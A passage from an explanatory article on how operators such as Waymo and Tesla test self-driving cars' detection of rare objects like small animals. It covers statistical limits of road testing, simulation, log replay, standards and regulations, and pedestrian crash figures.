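In both cases the test produces about 1,000 surprises. Fixing them all can make the first car almost free of surprises but hardly improves the second. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost too much even if all the evidence on known hazards is favourable.

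It is an open question whether the real world looks like the second car, and Koopman's slide introducing the heavy tail has a question mark in its title. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the random variation in how people and automated cars drive follows a power law, a curve with a heavy tail. This makes a heavy tail of objects more plausible but doesn't measure one, because the result concerns driving behaviour.

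An operator could use its own records to estimate the chance that its next surprise will be of a new kind. The first car in Koopman's example would meet almost every kind of surprise more than once. The second would meet about 990 kinds exactly once among its 1,000 surprises, so the Good-Turing estimate of that chance would be 99%. Real fleets presumably lie in between. Publishing the number of kinds seen only once, along with the rules for sorting surprises into kinds, would do more to settle this argument than reporting another hundred million miles of driving.

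In the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman writes that companies have in effect conceded the point by relying on remote assistants, people who help a car remotely when its software is uncertain. He thinks robotaxis currently need them, except within very narrow limits. But a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and a car at 45 mph reaches a kitten 44 metres ahead in 2.2 seconds. The car must also detect that it needs help, and he notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly these situations. Remote help is therefore much more useful for a blocked street than for an animal running into the road.

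### Does a geofence make the problem finite?

One might hope that a heavy tail belongs to the world at large and that a geofence cuts it off. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The streets in the service area are fixed, and the operator chooses the hours and the weather.
2. Only a limited number of kinds of object and situation therefore occur there, and the operator can list them.
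3. They keep occurring at about the same rates, so past encounters represent future ones.
4. The fleet drives enough to collect evidence on each of them.
5. The evidence remains valid when the software changes.

If all of this held, the operator would at some point have tested everything that matters in the area, and could stop.

The streets are fixed, which helps a great deal with anything attached to them, such as the utility pole in Phoenix. But the number of things that can occur on those streets, even if finite, may be far too large for the operator to list. The 108 combinations came from only four factors, and every further yes-or-no factor, such as whether the animal is moving or partly hidden, doubles the number. Ten more factors bring it above 110,000. None of the objects has to be unusual, either. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the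 pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross if they want to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

Class-agnostic detection shortens the list considerably, which supports the case for a geofence, but it doesn't help with the person holding the sign.

The rates change over time. An area that opened in April has no record of deer in the autumn mating season or of pedestrians in heavy winter coats. Roadworks move from street to street, and food or building work draws animals in. Koopman lists local events such as the first day of school, foot races, Halloween and Anthrocon, a Pittsburgh convention where many visitors dress as animals. A detector's record may include thousands of people and hundreds of dogs but nobody dressed as a dog.

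Annual events are especially hard to gather evidence on. A fleet may pass thousands of children in costume on Halloween, but it passes them all in one evening's weather and mostly with one version of the software. Ten years of service provide only ten such evenings. Other things are too new to appear in earlier driving, however extensive. Rental electric scooters, for example, hardly existed in American cities before 2017.

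Making the area smaller shortens the list, but it also leaves room for fewer cars, which then take longer to collect evidence on each item. Enlarging it has the opposite problem. If an operator has shown a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in its old area and then has a fifth of its encounters in a new one, where the rate happens to be 1 in 100, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028

or nearly three times the old one. The old figure was correct but no longer describes the service. Hauer and colleagues make the same point about collecting data: more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that are common in the mountains.

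The strong version of the argument fails, mainly because rates change and the list has no natural end, but a weaker version holds. Within one area, an operator can measure how often new types appear each season and whether that number is falling. It can also delay expansion, or close the area in conditions for which it has little evidence. Both would be much harder for a company that let its cars drive anywhere from the first day.

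### After a software update

The rule of three applies to a single version of the detector, and operators change their software far more often than cities change their streets. When an operator retrains the network, the rule doesn't carry over to the new version, because the 3,000 clean encounters were recorded with the old one.

If the service with 500 cars replaced its detector every month, each version would be used for 2.25 million miles and encounter about 22 objects of the class that appears once per 100,000 miles. If a version missed none of them, that would show only that its miss rate was below about 13%. Its road record alone could not show a much lower rate, because the version would be replaced after a month.

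Retraining can also fail to fix the original problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that networks trained as a single unit, from sensor to steering, are harder to correct, but calls this speculation.

Operators usually test an update by log replay, which means running the new software on old recordings. This is fast and cheap, and it lets them use past driving as evidence about the new version. Suppose the old version detected every object in 3,000 recorded encounters, and the new version does too. By the rule of three, they can then be 95% confident that the update introduces a miss in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.

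Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that reusing recorded drives as tests generally amounts to random testing and that each new system needs new test cases. In the 2019 paper, Hauer and colleagues illustrate this with a car that changes lanes into a gap that is too small. A new version keeps a larger distance, so it doesn't change lanes, and the recording no longer tests a lane change.

This objection is stronger for driving decisions than for perception, because a kitten in a recording is still there to detect whatever the new planner would have done. But if the new version would have braked a second earlier, the later frames show views it would never have had. A change of sensors is a bigger problem, since images from a Waymo car with 29 cameras don't show what the newer model with 13 would have recorded.

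The recordings must also stay out of training. A network trained on those 3,000 encounters may have memorised them, so detecting them all is little evidence that it would detect the next one. The same problem develops gradually if engineers only look at the results and adjust the software until every encounter passes. An operator therefore needs a supply of fresh encounters, which it lacks for rare classes.

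### Pooling cities

Ten services of 500 cars each would together collect 3,000 encounters in about 13 months, instead of the 11 years one service would need. Pooling their encounters is reasonable if an object such as a cat is about as hard to detect in one city as in another, which is probably close to true for many objects.

Pooling can hide a higher miss rate in one city. If only 60 of the 3,000 encounters come from the one foggy city, a record of no misses there shows only that its miss rate is below 5%, even though the upper bound for all ten cities together is 0.1%. An operator has too few misses to compare cities that way, but it can compare the distances at which cars first detect a cat, since every encounter yields a distance. If cars first detect cats at 25 metres in the foggy city and at 50 metres elsewhere, 60 encounters are enough to show that the foggy city's data shouldn't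 be pooled with the rest.

### Sampling hard cases more often

Testers can look for hard encounters or stage them instead of waiting for them to happen, then adjust the results to account for how often they occur naturally. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of encounters with animals are hard, and the detector misses 5% of those and 1 in 100,000 of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then about 0.05%. A random sample of 3,000 encounters would contain, on average, about 30 hard ones and one or two misses, but about one sample in five would contain no misses.

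Now suppose that testers use 1,500 hard encounters and 1,500 easy ones. They can expect 75 misses, nearly all of them hard. Hard encounters make up 50% of the sample but 1% of the road, so each counts for 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of an ordinary encounter, while each easy one counts for 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The estimated miss rate is

(75 × 0.02) / 3,000 = 0.05%

This answer is correct and far more precise than one based on one or two misses. The engineers also have 75 failures to study.

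In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested simulated highway driving with an adaptive form of importance sampling, which learns where the dangerous cases lie and was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, now has a tool called Meteor that searches for failures. In *Driving The Long Tail*, on the company's website, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that adding data and computing power alone is too slow a way to reach a very low error rate in rare situations. They are promoting their own product, but the arithmetic of rare encounters supports them on this point.

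The savings depend on knowing which cases are easy. One unexpected miss among the 1,500 easy encounters would add 1.98 / 3,000, or 0.07 percentage points, to the estimate, more than all 75 hard misses combined. Even with no misses among them, the miss rate for easy cases could still be as high as 1 in 500 by the rule of three, so the sample can't by itself show that the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000. Fortunately, ordinary driving supplies mostly easy encounters.

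Testers also have to know what share of encounters are hard cases. If the share is 3% instead of 1%, the same 75 misses mean a miss rate of 0.15%. That share has to be measured by driving in the service area, because closed-course tests and simulations can't supply it. It will rise when an operator that used to close at 11pm starts running all night.

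## How operators test perception before and after opening an area

Because neither staged tests nor ordinary driving gives enough evidence alone, operators combine several methods, starting on a private track and ending with passengers on board. Waymo has described its approach in papers and blog posts since 2020, but these contain few results that an outsider could check.

### Closed-course tests

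On a closed course, testers put a dummy, a prop or an actor in the car's way and record how far away the car detects it. They can count every miss because they know exactly what is there and where, whereas nobody has a list of everything on a public road.

Each run gives a detection distance as well as a pass or fail, so even a few runs can be informative. Suppose a car approaches a kitten-sized dummy 20 times at 35 mph and detects it at 31 metres on average, 3 metres more than it needs to stop. If the distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 metres, the car detects the dummy too late about 23% of the time, even though the average distance is long enough.

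However, the result applies only to the dummy. A toy cat may reflect infrared lidar pulses better or worse than real fur, and it doesn't crouch, bolt or turn its reflective eyes towards the headlights. Actors can wear costumes or lie down, but only where a missed detection can't hurt them. Testing is also slow. At one run every ten minutes, a crew completes 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 3,000 runs would take more than 60 shifts, and most would repeat the same few dummies against the same background.

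*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that Waymo uses its tracks mainly to make recordings. Staff act out a conflict, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a delivery truck, in front of a car that records the scene with its sensors. They rehearse with one participant moving at a time, mark a line that nobody may cross, and use mannequins when the scene is too dangerous for people. Engineers then turn the recording into a simulation for testing each new software release. They can also make the simulated conflict more urgent by changing the other participants' positions or speeds, without anyone having to step in front of a moving car.

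### Waymo's collision-avoidance test

Before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran the candidate software through more than 13,000 scenarios. Most came from recorded sensor data. Engineers built others entirely in software because staging them would have been too dangerous or required something the track lacked, such as a tram.

Every scenario begins with a surprising move by someone else. Waymo compares the car's response with that of NIEON, its model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Within each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, the car must have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. "Likely" means a probability of at least 10% for an adult pedestrian and at least 1.5% for a child. The threshold is lower for children because the injury model doesn't account for age. Waymo reports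 that the software met both requirements.

The test covers people but not animals or debris. Kusano and colleagues write that 48% of the scenarios involved a potential conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the other 52% a potential conflict with a vehicle.

Waymo also selects scenarios by how hard they are for its model driver. Scenarios that the model driver always passes or always fails are of little use, because they don't distinguish good reactions from bad ones. But a person lying on a well-lit, empty street is easy for an attentive driver and may be very hard for a detector. Kusano and colleagues leave such detection failures to Waymo's other tests.

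The scenarios also don't cover every possible appearance of every object, because that would require hundreds to thousands of times as many. Instead, Waymo checks separately whether its sensing system can perceive various types of road user, and on that basis assumes that results for one version of an object hold for other versions. Kusano and colleagues don't report the check's results. The assumption is doubtful for rare classes, because two of the cars in the IIHS tests failed to react to a dummy once it wore reflective strips.

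The score also reflects the whole system, so it can change for reasons unrelated to perception. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the old one because the car now braked early and hard instead of braking lightly and passing close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and changed nothing. Small changes in the score can also be noise. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with identical software, the collision score for a group typically moved by up to 1.5% of the group's scenarios, which is five or six scenarios in a group of average size. That may be more than the number of scenarios in the group that feature a child in a costume.

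### Log replay

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo calls log replay a "simulated deployment" and uses it to estimate how a release would perform in driverless service in a given area.

It is especially useful for comparing two versions. Suppose the old version detected 960 of 1,000 recorded animals in time and the new one detects 970. The new version may have found 25 that the old one missed and missed 15 that the old one found. If those 15 are nearly all cats at night, the update has made the service worse for cats, although the total has improved. Engineers can look for such losses without labelling everything by running both versions on the same driving and having people review only the moments where the two disagree. This method does not reveal anything that both versions miss.

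Replay can't show how other road users would have reacted if the car had behaved differently. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls replay insufficient for this reason and says it also runs closed-loop simulations, in which other road users respond to the car. This matters for a dog, which may react to the car, but hardly at all for a ladder in the lane. Someone then has to decide how a simulated dog responds to a braking car, with few recordings of real dogs to go by.

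### Inserting objects into recorded scenes

If the recordings contain no ladder at night, engineers can add one to a real night-time recording. They place a three-dimensional model of a ladder in the lane and recalculate what each sensor would have measured. Because the rest of the street stays the same, they can also test one property of an object at a time. For example, they can swap a ginger cat for a grey one to measure how much detection distance depends on colour.

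The calculation has to be right for every sensor:

- A dog recorded at 15 metres has nine times as many lidar points as it would have at 45 metres, so engineers have to thin them out. They also have to delete the points on the road behind the dog, because its body would have blocked those pulses.
- A photograph taken in daylight is too smooth for a night scene. With 10,000 photons per pixel, random variation is about 1% of the brightness, while with 100 photons it is 10%. A detector could find the pasted cat because it is ten times less grainy than the asphalt around it.
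- The cat needs a shadow, and the headlights have to light it from the correct side.

An error here can make the object easier or harder to detect than a real one, and engineers may not know which.

Simulating fog is simpler than adding an animal, because one formula applies to the whole scene. Light fog was within the ODD for San Francisco and Phoenix, so Waymo repeated its entire collision-avoidance evaluation with simulated light fog. How reliable the results are depends on how closely the altered sensor data resemble real fog, and Kusano and colleagues give no figure for that resemblance.

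### Generated scenes

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the World Model, which generates the whole scene. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an enormous collection of videos to produce interactive three-dimensional worlds. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that older simulators are limited by the driving data a company has collected, while this one lets Waymo explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet".

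Engineers can control the model by changing what the car does, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing the scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a Texas longhorn, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a car-sized tumbleweed. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage.

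Waymo demonstrates six times of day and five kinds of weather, which would make 30 versions of one scene. An engineer could add a generated child in a costume to each version, see where detection fails, and investigate those failures on the track or in recordings. Detecting the child in all 30 would be weaker evidence, because the same generator makes every version and any error in how it draws the costume would appear in all of them.

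The published examples are also spectacular but not difficult to detect. The lidar used in the kitten calculations would record about 2,500 points from an elephant 3 metres tall and 5 metres long at 44 metres, compared with ten from the kitten. Class-agnostic detection should stop the car even if the software can't identify the elephant. These scenes are better for testing what the car does next, such as whether it leaves the animal enough room.

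A generator may be least reliable for the grey kitten, because smoothing and compression have usually removed such faint contrasts from internet videos. Unless later training on Waymo's own sensor data restores them, a generated kitten could have the wrong contrast and noise. Generated lidar data for unusual animals may also be inaccurate, because a video of a lion contains no measurement of how its coat reflects infrared pulses.

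### Measuring the gap between simulated and real data

The most direct measurement compares real encounters with simulated copies of them. An operator could take 200 recorded dogs, generate a copy of each at the same distance and in the same light, and run the same detector on both sets. Suppose the detector first detects the real dogs at a median distance of 41 metres and the copies at 52. A car at 45 mph needs 44 metres to stop, so it would pass most of the simulated tests but fail most of the real ones.

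The medians could also agree by accident if the simulation made pale dogs too hard to detect and dark dogs too easy. Engineers should compare each dog with its simulated copy and check the differences separately by colour, size and light.

Another approach is to train one detector on real animals and another on simulated ones, then test both on real animals. If the detector trained on simulated animals has much lower recall, the simulated animals lack something that detectors need to learn to recognize real ones.

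Research on debris suggests the gap can be large. RPL, the method trained on pasted objects, scored far higher on pasted debris than on real debris, though the scenes in the two tests also differ.

Waymo compares its simulator with reality before each driverless launch. Staff restage about 70 scenarios on a track, using the same software and soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. A safety driver sits behind the wheel but doesn't stop the car from hitting a mannequin. Waymo requires at least as many collisions in the simulation as on the track. The simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one in most runs, which means it slows no earlier. To keep the simulated software from running faster than it would in a real car, Waymo gives each part of it a delay at least as long as 95% of its running times on the road.

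This is a sensible check for whether the simulator overstates how well the car stops, but it provides much less evidence about rare objects. The mannequins represent only pedestrians and cyclists. Most of the simulated scenarios use real sensor data, so the check barely tests the quality of generated data. The totals could also match even if the simulated collisions occurred in different scenarios from the real ones.

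Kusano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that testing that relies heavily on synthetic scenarios should also use validated, realistic simulation of sensors and perception. Waymo's announcement of the World Model shows many scenes but includes no measurement of how closely they match real sensor data. Waymo could make that comparison for dogs using its own recordings, but presumably not for elephants, since it has probably never recorded one in traffic.

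### Driving a new city with safety drivers

Before opening an area, Waymo drives there with trained staff behind the wheel to learn what is on the streets and how often it appears. In San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, where its driverless service already ran. Gatherings of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Scooter riders and skateboarders passing close by at speed were 17 times as common in the two city centres as in Chandler. Waymo added scenarios to match, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd into the car's path.

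When a safety driver takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done without the takeover. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict, and found that its scenario collection didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in new ways. Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the collection already covered most events, and they added scenarios for the rest. It also means that after years of work in Arizona, the collection didn't cover a quarter of these events in the new areas. They don't report a second review, which would have shown how far the additions reduced that share.

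A safety driver is also an independent observer. If the car fails to slow for a cat, the driver may see the cat and report it, even if the sensor data show no problem. This helps least on dark streets, where people also miss grey cats. Test fleets also drive too few miles to encounter rare classes often. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day for 90 days cover 180,000 miles, so they can expect to encounter a class that appears once every 100,000 miles about twice.

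### Deciding whether to open

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release for particular places. They include the collision-avoidance test, a predicted collision rate and compliance with traffic rules. The staff responsible for each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board weighs the criteria together without a formula. Still, a single event has blocked an entire release or led Waymo to restrict one already in service.

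One of Waymo's criteria covers vulnerable road users, including pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Animals aren't in this category, and no other criterion names them, although a collision with one could still count under the broader criteria. Another criterion covers how fast Waymo is discovering new kinds of scenario with a high potential for injury, which resembles the Good-Turing estimate. Favarò and colleagues don't publish that rate or the numerical targets for any criterion, so readers can't tell what would count as a failure.

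They explain that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) likewise says there is no consensus on how a company should show it is ready. That is a fair reason for not proposing an industry standard, but Waymo could still publish its own targets.

Waymo also has people who question the process. A team of safety experts who neither developed nor ran the tests writes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its ODD. Another reviewer then checks the safety case for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so this is not an outside check.

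### Opening in stages

According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo can limit an approved release by excluding difficult conditions such as denser fog, sending the software to a few cars at a time, capping the fleet's total mileage and deciding how to divide that mileage among cities. Two cities with the same limit on rainfall may get very different amounts of rain, so the same software can carry more risk in one than in the other.

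In California, public agencies approve some of the stages. Waymo submitted an updated passenger safety plan for an expansion of its driverless service on March 26, 2025, and the California Public Utilities Commission approved it on May 19 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003*, 2025). A later Waymo filing includes another change to its operational design domain (ODD), which the Department of Motor Vehicles approved on November 21, 2025.

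Staging limits the harm if the software is worse than expected, but it is a poor test of rare classes because the mileage cap also limits the number of encounters. Suppose the first stage covers 500,000 miles and the cars encounter a loose dog once every 100,000 miles. A detector that misses one dog in 20, which is far too many, still has a 77% chance of detecting all five. An operator that widens the area because nothing went wrong therefore has little evidence that the detector is reliable for dogs.

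Hours work in the same way. When Tesla's Austin service closed at 10pm, its cars gained no experience of the streets at 3am.

### Finding misses that the car did not notice

After launch, the operator has far more driving data to learn from, but a person or another system has to find the objects the car didn't detect.

Offline labelling does this with hindsight. A car has a fraction of a second to interpret each frame, while a computer in a data centre can take minutes, use a larger network and look at later frames. Suppose a car approaches a sitting kitten at 45 mph. At 44 metres, the lidar in the earlier example puts ten points on the kitten. If the software combines every frame from there to 16 metres, it has about 400 points and a much sharper camera image. Once the software has identified the kitten at 16 metres, it can trace the animal back through the earlier frames and mark its position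 in each. Engineers can then compare these marks with the car's own list of objects. If the kitten was in view from 50 metres but the car didn't list it until 20, they have found a dangerously late detection, even if the car steered safely past.

Waymo says it uses "advanced auto-labelers" to categorise driving data, but publishes no error rates for them. Auto-labelling works less well for a cat that darts across the road at 40 metres and vanishes, because there is no later, closer view to learn from.

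Disagreement between sensors can also point to a missed object. If lidar picks up a small moving cluster of points where the camera detected nothing, the camera may have missed a cat. The cluster could also be steam or a leaf, so people have to check a sample of these cases. A fleet with only cameras can compare overlapping views or successive frames, but darkness affects all of them at once. Its developer can fit lidar to a few test cars to get an independent reference.

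Waymo also uses an AI system called the Critic to search its driving logs for poor driving. The Critic flags events, engineers generate better responses to train on, and the simulator tests the result. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this process in detail. The post gives no detection figures for animals, although Waymo published it after several deadly incidents involving pets, as Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*.

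The Critic may fail to flag a cat that the driver missed, for two reasons. First, if the car passes the cat smoothly, its driving looks faultless to anyone who doesn't know the cat was there. Second, Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three may have trouble recognising the same unusual animal. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework", and sharing a foundation model brings back some of that risk. The larger versions of the Critic may well detect more than the compact software in the car, but only a test on independently labelled animals would show how much more.

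People make good independent labellers, but a random sample of video contains few rare objects for them to label. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and reviewers watch 1% of the video, they watch 20,000 miles, or 800 hours at 25 mph. A class of object that appears once every 100,000 miles would appear in their sample about once every five weeks. If the detector misses one in 100 of these objects, the reviewers would find a miss about once every ten years. Reviewers therefore need a search that selects video from likely places, such as streets near parks at night, but they won't see any misses in the video it leaves out.

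A driverless car can fail to detect a small animal and hit it without the operator noticing. When a car weighing 2,200 kilograms hits a one-kilogram kitten at 25 mph, the car slows by about 5 millimetres per second, less than it does on many bumps in the road. A 30-kilogram dog slows it by about 15 centimetres per second, which is easier to detect. Microphones and low-mounted cameras might register the kitten. Otherwise, the operator depends on reports from riders and people nearby, whose feedback Waymo says it uses. But Waymo's cars often drive without a passenger, and the fewest people are on the streets late at night, when cats are hardest to see.

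### Estimating what every method missed

Two methods together can give an estimate of what both of them missed. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the car detects 180 animals in a set of recordings, offline labelling finds 190, and 171 are on both lists. The car detected 171 of the 190 that offline labelling found, or 90%. If it also detected 90% of all the animals, the total is

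180 × 190 / 171 = 200

The two lists together contain 180 + 190 − 171 = 199 different animals, so only about one escaped both.

This works only if the two methods miss animals independently. Suppose another 20 animals were so dark, small or hidden that neither method could find them. All three counts would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 200 when the true number was 220, and the car's true recall would be 82% instead of the estimated 90%. Adding a third method helps only if it can find some of those 20.

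Sensors record too little of some animals to detect them, such as a grey kitten that a camera-only car passes on an unlit road, a cat asleep under a parked robotaxi with no sensor below the floor, or a small animal hidden by a kerb until the car has gone by. If nobody sees the encounter and the animal survives, the encounter leaves no trace. Of the methods described here, only closed-course tests can measure this kind of miss, because the testers know that the object is there.

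### Tesla's safety report and version 15

Tesla's published figures mostly concern FSD Supervised, its driver aid, and they measure collisions rather than detection. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the results of the company's October report for North America, which covers 12 months:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually with active safety features on | 2,031,221 |
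| Average American driver, according to Tesla | 660,164 |

Nobody outside Tesla has audited these figures. A collision counts against FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, so Tesla can't improve the figure by having the software hand over control just before a crash. The News Wheel's *Tesla Responds to Waymo’s Calls for Transparency With New Safety Report* says that a collision is "major" if an airbag or another irreversible safety device deploys, and that Tesla declined to publish injury rates.

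These figures are almost useless for judging how well FSD avoids small animals. Running over a kitten doesn't set off an airbag, so FSD could hit every kitten in its path without changing its rate of major collisions. Drivers were also supervising FSD, and the table doesn't show how many collisions they prevented.

Version 15 bears more directly on perception. In release notes reproduced by Teslarati, Tesla lists better detection of "road signs, small animals, road debris, and chains". The notes give no figures, so they don't show how much detection has improved in the robotaxis, which share the new vision network. Tesla also says it trained the network on millions of internet videos. This could well help with rare classes, since wider pretraining produced most of the gain on them in the FOMO-3D experiments.

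Tesla has described its claimed 25-fold improvement in three ways. In its announcement, it promised "25x better handling of safety critical cases". In the release notes, it credited the vision network with improving "the critical intervention rate by 25x". Phil Duan, who leads self-driving work at Tesla, wrote that version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet. These claims differ because a driver may intervene where no crash would have followed, and a crash can happen without any intervention. Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what it measured the improvement against. Playtech.ro's *Tesla spune că noul FSD vede mai bine gropile și indicatoarele* points out that the figure doesn't mean a 25 times lower risk of a crash. That conclusion would require the test conditions, the version used for comparison and results from comparable traffic.

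Even if the claim about interventions is accurate, there may have been no progress on animals. Suppose version 14 needed 1,000 critical interventions over some distance, including ten for animals, and version 15 needs 40 over the same distance, again including ten for animals. The overall rate has improved 25-fold, but the rate for animals hasn't changed. The measure also depends on the driver noticing the danger. If neither the car nor the driver sees a kitten, nobody intervenes and the drive counts as a success.

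Version 15 also replaces the display that showed owners the objects FSD had detected. With the old display, an attentive driver could notice that a dog on the road was missing from the screen. The new one, Reality View, shows a realistic generated video of the surroundings. Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces this video, but it is unclear whether the car is taking into account a dog that appears in it.

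Musk soon scaled back an earlier claim of this kind. In 2024 he said that version 12.4 would drive 5 to 10 times as many miles per intervention, but a month later he spoke of a doubling with version 12.5, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024). The only public data for checking this came from volunteers, who had recorded 181 miles per critical disengagement with version 12.3.6 and 331 with version 12.5. The second figure was based on just 1,591 miles and about five disengagements, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 140 to 980 miles. The change could therefore have been anything from a slight deterioration to a fivefold improvement.

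## What regulators ask for, and what the road record shows

Most of the main rules and standards for driverless cars require the company to search for hazards and explain how it has dealt with them. None sets a maximum miss rate for any class of object or requires operators to publish detection results by class. Waymo sets its own limits on how often its system may fail, but it doesn't publish them.

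### Three voluntary standards

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A camera that works as designed but can't pick out a grey kitten is an example. The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour:

| | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
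|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm with tests | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No specific action | Search for these situations and show that the remaining risk is small |

A pedestrian in reflective strips was an unknown danger for any carmaker that hadn't tested with one, and became a known danger once someone did. The developer has to reduce both known and unknown dangers until the remaining risk is acceptable. But the developer also proposes what "acceptable" means and chooses how to estimate the unknown dangers, so two companies can follow the standard and accept very different rates of failing to detect dogs.

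UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Phil Koopman, whose heavy-tail argument appears earlier, was its principal author. The standard first appeared in 2020, and its third edition dates from 2023. Its long lists of prompts include unusual pedestrians, animals and debris, and the developer must address each prompt or explain why it doesn't apply. This makes it hard to overlook animals entirely, but the standard sets no pass mark for detecting them, and the company can keep its safety case confidential.

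ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. Its three main groups of terms cover scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as light and rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). An operator could use it to state that its cars drive on unlit streets at up to 25 mph, and a regulator could then ask for tests in those conditions. The description alone is not evidence that the car can detect anything there.

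All three standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

### European, UN and Californian rules

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a numerical requirement, suggesting an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for new systems. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system meets the limit. The regulation also lists wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo among the hazards a system may have to detect and respond to. But the limit covers deaths from all causes together, so a system could meet it while failing to detect most cats.

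UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping with a driver on board, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it has little bearing on robotaxis. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was still a draft in January 2026, with a vote planned for June. The draft relied on safety cases, tests and reporting from cars in service. New UN regulations normally take effect about six months after formal notification, so on that timetable this one would not apply before early 2027. The United States doesn't take part in the agreement that makes such regulations binding.

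In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars. Under the rules introduced in 2018, an applicant had to describe the ODD and identify common conditions, such as fog, wet roads and construction zones, in which its cars couldn't operate reliably. The state has since revised its rules. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions that police can issue citations to the operators of driverless cars from July 2026. Citations punish bad driving that an officer has seen, but they don't require proof beforehand that a car can detect a wheelchair user.

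### The American braking standard and its dummies

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, comes closer to a perception test. It requires new light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and pedestrians. In the pedestrian tests, the car approaches a dummy at up to about 40 mph and must stop without touching it. An adult dummy crosses the road, stands in the lane or walks along it, by day and in the dark. The test with a child dummy, which runs out from behind parked vehicles, takes place only in daylight, although Li and colleagues found that detectors miss children somewhat more often at night.

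The standard also includes two tests for false alarms. The car has to drive over a steel plate on the road, and between two parked cars, without braking hard. These tests are sensible because a system that brakes for everything would otherwise pass. But the plate is the only loose object in the standard's tests, and the car is supposed to drive over it. None of the tests includes a ladder, an animal, a wheelchair user or a person lying down.

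Manufacturers don't have to meet the standard in the 2024 rule until September 1, 2029. In January 2025, a group representing carmakers asked a federal court to review the rule. Even once the standard applies, IIHS tests with reflective strips suggest that a car that stops for the standard dummies may still fail to react to someone in different clothes.

### Pedestrian injuries per mile

Since the rules don't produce detection rates, the public has to judge robotaxis largely by their crashes. Waymo reports that its driverless cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles through June 2026. That is 93% fewer than the 93 it would have expected from average human drivers over the same distance.

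Seven crashes is a small enough count for chance to affect the estimate. If crashes occur independently, a count of seven is compatible with a long-run average between 2.8 and 14.4. The reduction could therefore be between about 84% and 97%, ignoring any error in the human figure.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
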